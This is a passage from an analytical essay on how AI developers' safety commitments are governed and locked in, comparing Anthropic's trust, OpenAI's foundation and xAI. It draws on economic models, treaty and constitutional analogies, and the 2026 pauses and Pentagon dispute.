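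Later events have weakened the original charge. The trust's appointees became a majority on the board, the trust gained vetoes over outside reviewers and some risk assessments under the safety policy, and investors can no longer outvote the founders. Listing should also help, because American securities rules generally require a public company to disclose a director's removal within four business days, and to explain the circumstances if a director resigns over a disagreement about its policies. Until November 2026, Anthropic could have settled such a conflict privately.

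The charge is harder to answer when it concerns management. The trustees are not known to have removed a director or stopped a decision that the founders wanted, so there is no record of what happens when they try. An override threshold can also affect the trustees' behaviour without anyone invoking it, as Lohmann's central banker adjusts policy to avoid being overruled. The trustees and outsiders who rely on the trust need to know how many founders and employees would have to vote against the trustees to override them, and Anthropic would lose little by stating that number prominently.

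### What the OpenAI Foundation controls

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later put its business into a subsidiary. In the recapitalisation of October 2025, the subsidiary became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation received about 26% of the stock, then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant for more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Microsoft held about 27%.

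The foundation has special voting rights, which don't depend on its stake, that let it appoint every director of OpenAI Group and replace any of them at any time. On paper, this is a stronger position than the trust has at Anthropic, where the founders' votes decide who fills the remaining seats. OpenAI's employees also have no known power to overrule the foundation.

But the foundation is also an investor, and it can make larger grants if OpenAI Group makes more money. Because the two boards have nearly the same members, they count as one veto player under Tsebelis's absorption rule.

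Zico Kolter, who chairs the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, is only an observer on the company's board. He can therefore vote to stop a release without having approved the budget that depended on it.

### The terms that two attorneys general hold

Much of this depends on the conditions that the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained before the recapitalisation. Delaware's terms limit the overlap between the two boards and protect the safety committee's power to halt a release. They also preserve the foundation's power to appoint and remove the company's directors, keep the committee within the foundation, and require the foundation to give the attorney general advance notice of significant changes in governance.

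California's attorney general signed a separate memorandum of understanding that covers safety and the use of the charity's assets and commits OpenAI to staying in the state.

These conditions are harder for OpenAI to change than its own safety framework, since an official outside the company has to agree or at least not sue. Neither attorney general owns OpenAI stock, and California has shown it will confront the company by suing it over its security failures. But both are elected politicians with many other duties, and their successors may care less about the agreements or want something different from OpenAI.

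The officials can also relax the terms. A critic of the structure told Fortune that if it made it hard for OpenAI to sell shares at a reasonable price, he wouldn't be surprised if the company asked for changes to the October 2025 agreement. The public has no vote on such a request, though people could lobby an elected official to refuse it.

Anthropic's trustees are fairly independent of management, but insiders can overrule them. Most of OpenAI's overseers are insiders, though outsiders protect the rules that give the overseers their powers. A better lock would combine these strengths, so that people with no stake in the company chose its directors and nobody inside the company could take that power away.

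### Benefit-corporation status

Both companies are also public benefit corporations under Delaware law, so their directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the public benefit named in the charter and the interests of people the company affects. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to show the difference. Twitter's directors could hardly refuse such a high offer, even if they thought Musk was the wrong owner for a public forum. Directors of a benefit corporation have more freedom to refuse.

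The status allows directors to be cautious but seldom requires it. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they must own at least 2% of the stock or, at a listed company, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth. Many Anthropic investors would qualify. They would have to persuade a judge that the directors were conflicted or uninformed, or had made a choice no sensible person would approve. Directors who dropped a safeguard for stated competitive reasons could usually defend themselves.

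A company can also give up its benefit corporation status. Musk's AI company, xAI, registered as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023. CNBC reported in August 2025, citing state records, that xAI had dropped the status by May 2024 without announcing it. Musk was suing OpenAI around that time for abandoning its charitable mission. As far as is known, no trust or foundation could veto xAI's decision. Under Delaware's default rule, Anthropic's board would have to propose such a change and a majority of the voting stock would have to approve it. The founders could supply that majority, but the trust's directors could refuse to propose the change.

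### One proposal at three companies

Suppose each company has promised not to release a model until outside experts have tested its safeguards. The tests delay every release by a month, and some senior managers want to drop the promise. These people and bodies could stop them:

| Company | Who could stop it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | By not proposing the change |
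| Anthropic | Board | By voting it down |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | By replacing Class T directors |
| OpenAI | Company leadership | By rejecting the change |
| OpenAI | Company's board | By reversing the leadership's decision |
| OpenAI | Foundation's board | By replacing the company's directors |
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | By requiring the tests before each release |
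| xAI | Musk | By overruling his managers |

At Anthropic, if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer support the change, four of the seven directors must still approve it. The board must also consult the trustees, who can try to persuade the directors they elected if they object. If that fails, the trustees can replace some of those directors before the vote.

The trustees' best chance to protect the promise is during the consultation, and they should insist on enough time for it. If they wait until afterwards, the change may already be in force. The safety policy leaves it to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to propose changes, so a new board majority might have to threaten to dismiss the chief executive to restore the promise. Meanwhile, the founders and employees could be organising to overrule the trust.

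At OpenAI, the leadership would decide whether to delete the promise of outside tests from the framework, and the company's board could reverse the decision. The foundation's board could replace the company's directors, but it is unlikely to act against them because most of its members sit on both boards. The safety committee may have no veto over the framework's wording, but it can demand outside tests before each release and halt any release that lacks them, so the testing could continue even if the promise were deleted.

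The attorneys general could go to court over the broken condition if management defied the committee, but they would have little to enforce if the committee agreed with management, because the conditions allow the committee to stop a release but do not require it to.

xAI is now part of SpaceX, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that SpaceX's recent share offering concentrated power with Musk. A regulator could still punish xAI for breaking the law, and customers could leave. Inside the company, the managers would have to persuade one person.

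## How rigid a safety commitment should be when knowledge changes fast

Requiring someone else's consent to change a safety policy prevents the person who controls the company from weakening it alone, but it also makes the policy's mistakes harder to fix. AI developers learn quickly that some of their tests and safeguards were badly chosen, so some proposals to loosen a commitment will be right. How hard it should be to loosen a commitment depends largely on how many of those proposals are right.

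### When a stricter rule pays

Let *q* be the share of proposed loosenings that are warranted, meaning that a well-informed person with no stake in the company would support them. A stricter amendment rule blocks some changes of both kinds that would otherwise have passed. It pays if

(1 − *q*) × *u* × *H* > *q* × *w* × *C*

Here *u* is the extra share of unwarranted loosenings that the rule blocks, *H* is the expected harm from each unwarranted loosening, *w* is the extra share of warranted loosenings that the rule blocks, and *C* is the loss from blocking a warranted one.

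Suppose 70% of proposals are warranted, and the rule blocks 60% of the unwarranted ones and 50% of the warranted ones. Out of every 100 proposals, it then stops 18 bad changes and 35 good ones. The rule is worthwhile only if a bad change does more than about 1.9 times (35/18) as much harm as losing a good one. The table shows how this break-even ratio varies with *q*, and includes a more discerning rule that blocks only 10% of warranted changes.

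| Share of loosenings that are warranted | Break-even ratio if the rule blocks 60% of bad changes and 50% of good ones | Break-even ratio if it blocks 60% of bad changes and 10% of good ones |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 70% | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| 99% | 83 | 17 |

The discerning rule needs only a fifth of the ratio at every value of *q*. A company therefore gains much more from having someone who can tell good changes from bad ones than from a rule that obstructs both about equally.

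Blocking a good change can make a catastrophe more likely, for instance by keeping the security team busy with an obsolete requirement while a worse weakness goes unrepaired. The strictest rule is therefore not always best, even though a catastrophe would be extremely harmful. Both *H* and *C* may be very large, but the ratio between them is what matters.

Management knows most about the proposals, but it also has the strongest reason to overestimate *q*. An outside evaluator could instead grade a developer's past decisions to loosen its commitments. Anthropic makes this possible by publishing its old policies and marked-up comparisons, called redlines. The evaluator would need to read the redlines as well as the company's version history page. Obsolete found in 2025 that the page did not highlight changes to the original commitment on ASL-4, the safety level above ASL-3, although a linked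 redline discussed them.

Even a careful evaluator would have few cases. If seven out of ten past loosenings turned out to be warranted, the 95% confidence interval for *q* would run from about 35% to 93%, and the break-even ratio for the blunter rule would range from 0.4 to 12. The record also leaves out proposals that never reached the board. Once a stricter rule applies, managers may stop proposing their weakest changes, which would raise *q*. An evaluator should probably estimate *q* separately for different kinds of change, since a correction to a faulty test is more likely to be warranted than the removal of a safeguard just before a launch.

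### A minimum with discretion above it

*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) derives the best rule for a person who decides in advance how much freedom to leave himself over his savings, when he expects both to be tempted and to learn something useful. The same mathematics applies to a developer whose founders limit how managers may divide next year's computing budget between product work, *c*, and safety work, *k*.

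By the time the managers decide, they know *θ*, the value of product work that year. The founders want to maximise *θU*(*c*) + *W*(*k*), where *U*(*c*) is the benefit of product work and *W*(*k*) is the benefit of safety work. The managers maximise *θU*(*c*) + *βW*(*k*), with *β* below 1, so they give safety too little weight. If outsiders could verify *θ*, a contract could specify the right division for every case, and managers would need no discretion. Because only the managers can see *θ*, the founders face a trade-off in deciding how much discretion to give them.

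Managers who observe *θ* choose what unbiased managers would choose if product work were worth *θ*/*β*. When they ask for a moderate amount of computing power for products, they may have a good reason. But when *θ*/*β* exceeds the highest possible *θ*, no genuine need could justify the request, so the founders lose nothing by refusing it. If *θ* has an upper limit, then, the best rule always includes a minimum for safety work. Amador and colleagues also show that the minimum should bind in some less extreme cases, where managers could have had a good reason but probably didn't.

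The best rule is simply a minimum with complete freedom above it only under a further condition, called Assumption A. Let *F*(*θ*) be the share of cases with a value of *θ* or less, and *f*(*θ*) the density of cases at *θ*. Then *F*(*θ*) + (1 − *β*)*θf*(*θ*) must not fall as *θ* rises, up to the point where the minimum starts to bind. Roughly, cases must not become rarer too abruptly as the need for product work increases. Many common distributions satisfy this condition, and almost all do if the temptation is mild. Where it fails, the founders can do better by also forbidding some choices above the minimum.

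The next table gives an example in which *U* and *W* are logarithmic and *θ* is equally likely to take any value between 0.5 and 1.5 times its average.

| Strength of temptation (1 − *β*) | Minimum share of the budget for safety | How often the minimum binds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42% | 27% of the time |
| 20% | 44% | 50% of the time |
| 40% | 48% | 86% of the time |
| 50% or more | 50% | Always |

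The percentages would differ for real developers, but the pattern is general. A stronger temptation requires a higher minimum, and past a certain point the managers should have no discretion. Amador and colleagues apply the same result to national budgets, where the best constitution caps spending if the government values it more than citizens do.

Anthropic's current policy roughly follows this structure. Anthropic promises at least ASL-3 protections for chemical and biological risks regardless of what rivals do, and leaves most stronger safeguards to later judgement. But the theorem doesn't show that ASL-3 is the right minimum. It also assumes that nobody can lower the minimum later, whereas Anthropic's board can.

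The result also depends on needs having an upper limit. If they have none and extreme needs are common enough, the best rule in the model sets no minimum and leaves managers completely free. A developer that can imagine many emergencies worse than any it has planned for therefore has some reason to avoid a fixed minimum. A better response may be an emergency exception that someone outside management must confirm, because confirmation provides the verification that the model assumes is unavailable.

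Halac and Yared extend the model to governments whose shocks persist from one period to the next. The best rule then depends on what has already happened, and a government that could start afresh would choose a different rule. A developer's shocks probably persist too, since a rival that has caught up this year is likely to be close next year.

### How fast the measurements age

When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, language models were essentially chat programs. By 2026 they could write and run code, use computers and carry out long tasks without supervision. The company replaced its first policy after nearly 13 months. It released version 3.0 in February 2026 and the next four versions at intervals of 27 to 43 days.

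The quick biology tests that Anthropic relied on stopped being informative once its models passed most of them, which left the company uncertain about the risk. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, reports in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that more than nine months after activating ASL-3 as a precaution, and after helping with a large randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

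General measures of capability are also unsteady, as the seven-week median lead on Epoch AI's index and METR's difficulty in scoring GPT-5.6 Sol suggest. Forecasts have not been much more reliable. In February 2026, according to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching the policy's upper thresholds within two years. The company said it had met the automated research threshold in November, although it based this on models it expected to have.

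Other parts of a safety policy age much more slowly. A biology test may be useless within a year, but the reasons for having an outsider check the company's conclusions will be at least as strong. A single *q* for the whole policy therefore hides how much faster some clauses age than others.

### The dispute over version 3.0

Version 3.0, which dropped Anthropic's implied promise to pause, changed both kinds of clause at once. Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, defends the change without much regret. He thinks a rigid commitment helps if the people who wrote it predicted the future well enough, and otherwise makes it harder to do the right thing.

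His evidence is how the old requirements affected people's work. ASL-3 required strong defences against jailbreaks, which was ambitious but turned out to be possible. Meeting it took cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and he believes the company would not have managed it without something like the policy. The next levels seemed to require protection against state-backed thieves. He saw no plausible way to achieve that in two years without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be the same. This requirement didn't produce the same urgency as ASL-3, because staff could only try long shots or improve security gradually and hope that the deadline was far off.

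Karnofsky also felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models had not reached the upper thresholds, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. The formula doesn't include this pressure, because it arises even when nobody proposes an amendment. But the pressure comes from a company assessing itself when the result could have severe consequences, so the company could also reduce it by having someone else do the assessment.

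He thinks a unilateral pause would probably have failed anyway, because some rivals were close enough to treat it as an opportunity and Anthropic would have looked alarmist when the evidence of danger was ambiguous. He can imagine circumstances in which pausing alone would be right, but doubts he could define them in advance.

Critics replied that people make commitments because they expect to have good-sounding reasons to drop them later. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast. Another, aysja, had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the if-then structure that many people saw as the point of the policy, and added that people had made career decisions based on it. Karnofsky answered that there was probably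 some truth in this, but he had seen surprisingly few specific accounts of who had promised what and who had relied on it.

A promise to stop may also influence rivals before a race becomes close, much as a threat to retaliate may deter an attack, but only if they expect the company to keep it even when doing so looks useless. This is a good reason to make a promise firm at the start, but a weaker reason for Anthropic to have kept this one in 2026, because rivals knew the company could always revise its policy.

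Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with admitting early that it would not keep the promise, which he prefers to a silent breach later. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he still calls it a broken promise, and argues that the prospect of public anger was what enforced it. On this view, when Karnofsky complains that people treat any loosening as dishonourable, he is complaining about the enforcement. Mowshowitz also says that essentially nobody wants Anthropic to pause senselessly just because it once said it would. So both sides accept that some loosenings are right, and they disagree mostly about whether to trust the company to identify them.

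Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without a presumption against loosening. That is reasonable for readers who can check the merits, but outsiders mostly can't. If they think *q* is low or the harm from a bad change is high, that presumption is the best they can do.

He also rejects the idea that Anthropic can revise its policy whenever it likes, since he began pushing for this change in February 2025 and it took a year. Mowshowitz, however, says he has confirmed that the board approved it only "very recently". Much of that year presumably went on drafting the new policy and persuading colleagues, and no amendment rule required either step. Resistance from colleagues may be valuable, but it depends on who works at the company.

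Williams and Freund point out that the new policy also reversed the default. The old policy started with strong safeguards and let Anthropic weaken them if rivals were careless. The new one starts with weaker safeguards and adds stronger ones if rivals do the same or Anthropic has a clear lead.

Karnofsky argues well against the upper security requirements, which were vague and probably unattainable, and he is right that a company should be able to correct such mistakes. The critics have a stronger case about the procedure, because the board could remove the policy's most important promise by the same vote it would use to fix a faulty threshold. Mowshowitz is pessimistic, but he has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for a long time at real cost. The pause in general releases that Anthropic announced on 30 November might qualify, depending on how long it lasts.

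### Fast and slow lanes in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, has one procedure for changes that depend on new science and another for changes to its basic terms. The treaty lists the substances it controls and sets a timetable for cutting each one.

An **adjustment** changes the timetable for a substance already on the list. The treaty's secretariat must circulate the proposal at least six months before the meeting that decides on it. If countries try and fail to reach consensus, two thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, provided that this includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. It takes effect six months after official notice and binds every party, including any that voted against it.

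Adding a new substance or changing the treaty's structure requires an amendment. Countries can adopt the amendment by a two-thirds vote, but it binds only those that ratify it.

The difference between adjusting the Montreal Protocol and amending it has mattered in practice. The original treaty required countries only to halve their consumption of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s. As evidence of damage to the ozone layer grew, countries used an adjustment in 1990 to require rich countries to stop using them by 2000, and another in 1992 to move the deadline up to 1996. Neither change had to wait for national parliaments. Hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs and turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, were not on the treaty's list, so controlling them took an amendment. Countries agreed on it in 2016, and the United States did not ratify it until 2022.

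The faster amendment process still requires notice and the consent of two groups with different interests. It works partly because chemists can usually agree whether a substance is on the list. A developer's policy has no boundary that clear, and a number in a technical annex can decide whether a promise ever applies.

### A safety framework in three tiers

For a company with a seven-member board, independent trustees and outside evaluators, a tiered framework could look like this:

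| Tier | Contents | Who must agree to loosen it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Publishing a risk assessment before each release, having outsiders review it, and publishing changes to the policy | Trustees and stockholders, after a report by the evaluators | Six months |
| Middle | Minimum safeguards, descriptions of dangerous capabilities, and conditions for pausing | Five directors and the trustees | Two months, then a second vote |
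| Technical annex | Tests, scoring methods and numerical cut-offs | The executive who runs the policy, unless the evaluators object | Two weeks |

The board could tighten the middle tier or the annex immediately by an ordinary vote. Changing the core always requires stockholder approval, because the core is in the company's charter.

A company could cheat by putting a major loosening in the annex. One safeguard is to apply the old and new versions to every model the company has already tested. If any model above a threshold in the old version falls below it in the new one, the change belongs in the middle tier. For example, raising a cyberattack threshold from 10 hours of expert work to 40 would belong there if the company had tested a model that could complete attacks requiring 20 hours but not 40.

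The check would miss changes that affect only future models, such as Anthropic's clarification of its research threshold in April 2026. If no model had met either version of the threshold, the check would have shown no difference, even though the new wording was harder to satisfy. So the evaluators need the right to send a change to the middle tier on their own judgement.

Under this design, Anthropic could have replaced its exhausted biology tests in two weeks. Dropping the implied pause would have required the trustees' consent and a second vote. The company might still have got both, but it would have had to defend that change separately from the corrections that almost everyone supported.

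### Sunsets and scheduled reviews

A rule with a sunset clause expires on a set date unless someone renews it. A review clause only requires someone to reconsider the rule, which stays in force if they can't agree on a replacement. The difference matters for a safety commitment because people who want to end it can simply let it expire if it has a sunset clause.

The US ban on many semi-automatic weapons shows how a sunset clause works. Congress passed the ban in 1994 with a ten-year limit and did not renew it, so it lapsed in September 2004 without a repeal vote.

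Sunset clauses suit exceptions to a commitment better than the commitment itself. In Canada, a legislature can declare that a law applies despite certain constitutional rights, but the declaration expires after five years. Quebec used one to protect its 2019 ban on religious symbols for some public employees, and had to renew the declaration in 2024. A developer could likewise let any loosening of the middle tier expire after a year, so that the old commitment returns unless the board and trustees renew the change. They may come to approve renewals as a formality, but someone would still have to request each one.

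Tests could have expiry dates too. Jefferson proposed 19 years for a constitution, but a test of AI capabilities may need only six months. Once a test expired, the developer could no longer cite it as evidence that a model was safe, and would have to assume the dangerous capability was present until it had a better test. Anthropic did something similar when it activated ASL-3 without proof that the risk was high. This default can take a lot of work, and Karnofsky himself is unsure whether the defences against jailbreaks were worth the effort. But if an expired test still counted in the model's favour, the developer would gain by not replacing it.

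Commitments that should last need regular reviews. The Montreal Protocol requires its parties to reassess their control measures at least every four years, using a report from expert panels, and the measures stay in force during the review. A developer could review the annex of its commitment every three months, the middle tier every year and the core every four years.

More frequent reviews are not always better, because each one is also an opportunity to loosen the text. If every review had a 10% chance of dropping a good commitment by mistake, the commitment would have a 59% chance of lasting five years under annual reviews and 12% under quarterly ones.

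## Where firms differ from states

Supermajorities, eternity clauses and scheduled reviews developed in states or in treaties between them. A company that borrows these devices has no citizens to defend its rules, and it can lose customers to rivals while it follows those rules. It also holds its charter under laws that others can change, and the people its products put at risk did not elect its founders.

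### Who would defend the rules

In *Parchment and Politics*, the legal scholar Daryl Levinson asks why powerful people obey limits that exist only on paper. The courts don't explain this, because judges have no soldiers and depend on other officials to carry out their rulings. In 1957, the governor of Arkansas used the National Guard to keep black students out of a Little Rock high school, despite a federal court's desegregation order. The students could attend safely only after President Eisenhower sent in the army.

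The political scientist Barry Weingast argued in 1997 that a constitution holds when it helps citizens resist their ruler together. Suppose a country has two groups of citizens, and its ruler takes property worth 3 from one of them. Each group loses 1 by resisting, and resistance succeeds only if both take part. Successful resistance leaves the victims 2 better off, but it leaves the other group 1 worse off in the short term. The other group will join only if it thinks that letting the ruler keep the property would raise its own chance of losing 3 later by more than about 33 percentage points. The ruler can also buy that group's support with part of what he took.

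Even groups that want to help each other may disagree about what counts as a violation. A constitution settles this in advance, so each group knows when to act and can expect the other to act too. Weingast's main example is England. Charles II moved against his Whig opponents with Tory support, and James II then turned on the Tories as well. The two parties joined to remove James in 1688, and the Bill of Rights of 1689 listed specific things no monarch could do, such as raising taxes without Parliament's consent. A later king who did any of them could expect both parties to resist.

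Several groups could put pressure on an AI developer that broke its safety policy, but each has a reason not to.

| Group | What it can withhold | Why it might not act |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Their work | Many own shares or trust the chief executive |
| Customers | Revenue | A weaker safeguard rarely harms them directly, and may get them a better model sooner |
| Investors | Capital, and votes if their shares carry them | They usually gain from an earlier release |
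| Cloud providers | Computing power | They earn money from the developer, and some own part of it |
| The public | Votes for politicians who won't regulate | Few people follow these policies, and future victims don't know who they are |

In Weingast's example, the victims know they have lost something. But nobody can tell in advance who would die in a pandemic that an AI model helped cause, so the people with the most reason to oppose weakening a firm's safety commitments are not yet a group.

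OpenAI's staff did act together in November 2023, when they threatened to leave and forced the board to take back Sam Altman. The board had the legal power to dismiss him and had done so on 17 November, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. A law firm that later reviewed the episode for OpenAI concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but it didn't think Altman's conduct required his removal.

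Everyone else still had to decide whom to follow, and the board's brief explanation gave them no specific violation to object to. Altman's supporters could sign a letter, and Microsoft had offered to hire anyone who left. Employees also risked losing a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. Even Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal, signed the letter. Three of the four directors who had removed Altman left the board when he returned.

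The board never claimed that Altman had broken a published safety rule, so the episode doesn't show how staff would respond if a chief executive did. Employees have also acted together to support a restriction. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025, and employees didn't protest on the same scale.

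Companies lack reliable defenders of their safety commitments, which weakens any device, such as a trustees' veto or an independent safety panel, that gives a few people formal power over a popular chief executive. A company could partly make up for this by writing rules whose violation is easy to recognise and having outside evaluators publicly announce any breach. Staff would then have something more definite to rally around than a board's loss of confidence.

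The company could also make it cheaper to resign in protest. Employees often receive their shares over several years and lose any they haven't yet received if they leave early. A contract could release those shares to anyone who resigned after evaluators certified a serious breach. Staff who already wanted to leave would then have a reason to hope for a breach, so the evaluators would have to be people with no shares.

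### Rivals and the cost of restraint

A company's customers can switch to a rival within days, and its researchers and investors can leave almost as easily, whereas people rarely emigrate because their country keeps its constitution. Competition particularly weakens minimum safeguards and waiting periods, because how much a company loses by keeping them depends on what its rivals do in the meantime.

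Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended dropping the company's implied promise to pause by saying that a halt to training "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Duffy and Eadicicco, *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*). A defender of this position could mean that one company can't afford to stop, or that its stopping would not make the world safer. Evidence for one claim does not necessarily support the other.

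An early case supports the worry about safety. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished training the first Claude but decided not to release it, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Yet the company survived and was one of the leading developers within two years, so the case is also evidence that a company can afford some restraint.

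OpenAI and Anthropic both held back again in 2026. OpenAI paused some training in August, after the attack on Hugging Face. In September it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns raised by its own researchers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). He thought this had probably lost Anthropic much of a lead of several months.

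On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

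The halt to general releases that he announced the same day covers only some frontier models, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, and lasts until the company gets better at detecting and preventing misuse. Smaller-scale research continues. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, confirms that the training delay doesn't affect models already on sale, and Anthropic had released updated versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November.

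In early December, Anthropic expected to start pretraining in January but said it would wait longer if safety work had not progressed enough. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is between 12% and 23% of a lead that size. METR also estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a six-week delay now gives up about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then.

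Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is poor evidence of what investors thought of the delay. A long halt would test investors' tolerance more. thezvi relays a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic owes about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. That is roughly a billion dollars a week. Postponing one training run frees computers for other work, but a general halt would leave the company paying for capacity it couldn't fully use.

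The 2026 pauses therefore count against the claim that a leading developer can't withstand a pause of a few weeks or months. They are much weaker evidence about whether pausing makes the world safer, which depends on how rivals respond. Amodei thinks they can respond well. He says he asks people who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become more interested in the practice. OpenAI matched Anthropic's pledge to admit embedded evaluators, but a rival gives up much less by copying that pledge than by copying a halt.

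The pauses are also poor evidence about binding rules. Such rules matter most when they forbid something managers want to do, but here managers had already decided to wait. They also chose when the pauses began and can choose when to end them. Tech Trenches objects that no outsider saw Anthropic's original November date, and that the company alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough to resume.

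The delay probably happened, since Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement could bring legal liability. But a company could make such a pause much more like a rule by publishing at the start which results would end it and letting its evaluators certify those results.

The essay also roughly indicates how much competition limits a voluntary rule. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones, while Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on itself. Anthropic calls this an experiment, so some of the gap may be ordinary caution about a new procedure, but a company that waited 90 days alone would also give its rivals a large advantage.

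States are protected from competition in a way that firms are not, and a law covering every developer is the most direct substitute for that protection. Developers could also agree among themselves to slow down, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Agreements between rivals to restrict output are generally suspect under competition law. Government support is also uncertain. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed him, but President Trump refused, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

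Until there is a law, a developer could promise restraint on condition that its rivals do the same. If the condition covers every rival, one holdout releases everyone from the promise. Tech Trenches made this complaint about a pledge by Anthropic in June. A promise that depends on fewer rivals would be harder to escape. Alberto thinks Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier. If he is right, each could promise to match the other's pauses and ignore weaker competitors.

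### Laws that other people can change

A constitution is normally the highest law in its country, but a company's charter is valid only because a state's corporation law makes it so. In 1819, the US Supreme Court held that New Hampshire could not rewrite the charter of Dartmouth College, because the charter was a contract and the Constitution forbids states to impair contracts. States responded by reserving in advance the power to change corporate charters. Delaware's corporation law contains such a clause, so its legislature can change the rules for companies that already exist.

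Delaware created the public benefit corporation, the form that Anthropic and OpenAI use, in 2013. It has since amended the law twice, lowering the shareholder votes required to adopt and leave the form.

| Year of the law | Vote to become a benefit corporation | Vote to stop being one |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 90% of every class of stock, including non-voting stock | Two thirds of every class, including non-voting stock |
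| 2015 | Two thirds of the voting stock | Two thirds of the voting stock |
| 2020 | A majority of the voting stock | A majority of the voting stock |

The changes made the form easier to adopt but also easier to leave, even for companies that had adopted it under the old rules. A company that became a benefit corporation in 2014 lost much of its protection without amending its charter, unless that charter set its own threshold. Anthropic's founders can reach the current majority threshold on their own, but under a two-thirds rule they would also need about a third of the other votes.

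A company can also choose a different state's law, which no country can do. Tesla moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, after a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package.

These powers weaken unamendable cores and mission locks, which depend on the surrounding law staying the same. A drafter can protect against some changes by writing the voting threshold into the charter instead of relying on the state's default, and by requiring the same threshold for a move to another state. Also putting the commitment in a contract with an outside body would help, because courts protect ordinary contracts from later legislation better than they protect charters.

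A government can also make a company's rules very expensive to keep. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Anthropic, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon insisted from September 2025 on access to Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

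In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until that Friday to drop the remaining restrictions or risk losing the contract. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct private production. Anthropic dropped its implied pause the same week, though Duffy and Eadicicco found no clear link between that decision and the ultimatum. Anthropic kept the restrictions on surveillance and weapons.

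On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, 2026). Officials had mostly applied this label to foreign adversaries. The department ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in department work.

Anthropic challenged the decision under two statutes and got opposite results. On 27 August, a federal judge in California set aside the designation under one statute because that statute covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", not the open enforcement of a contract. The judge also found that the department had violated Anthropic's freedom of speech.

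On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The second statute covers the risk that anyone may "manipulate" how a product works, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks fits this description. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but considered them irrelevant, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The ruling doesn't bar Anthropic's products from the rest of the federal government.

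Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. On 18 November, the administration urged the full court to deny the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court does not appear to have decided yet. Anthropic argues that the majority's reading could reach every government contractor. Anthropic is a party to the case, but the reasoning seems to cover any developer that trains a model to refuse what the department considers authorised.

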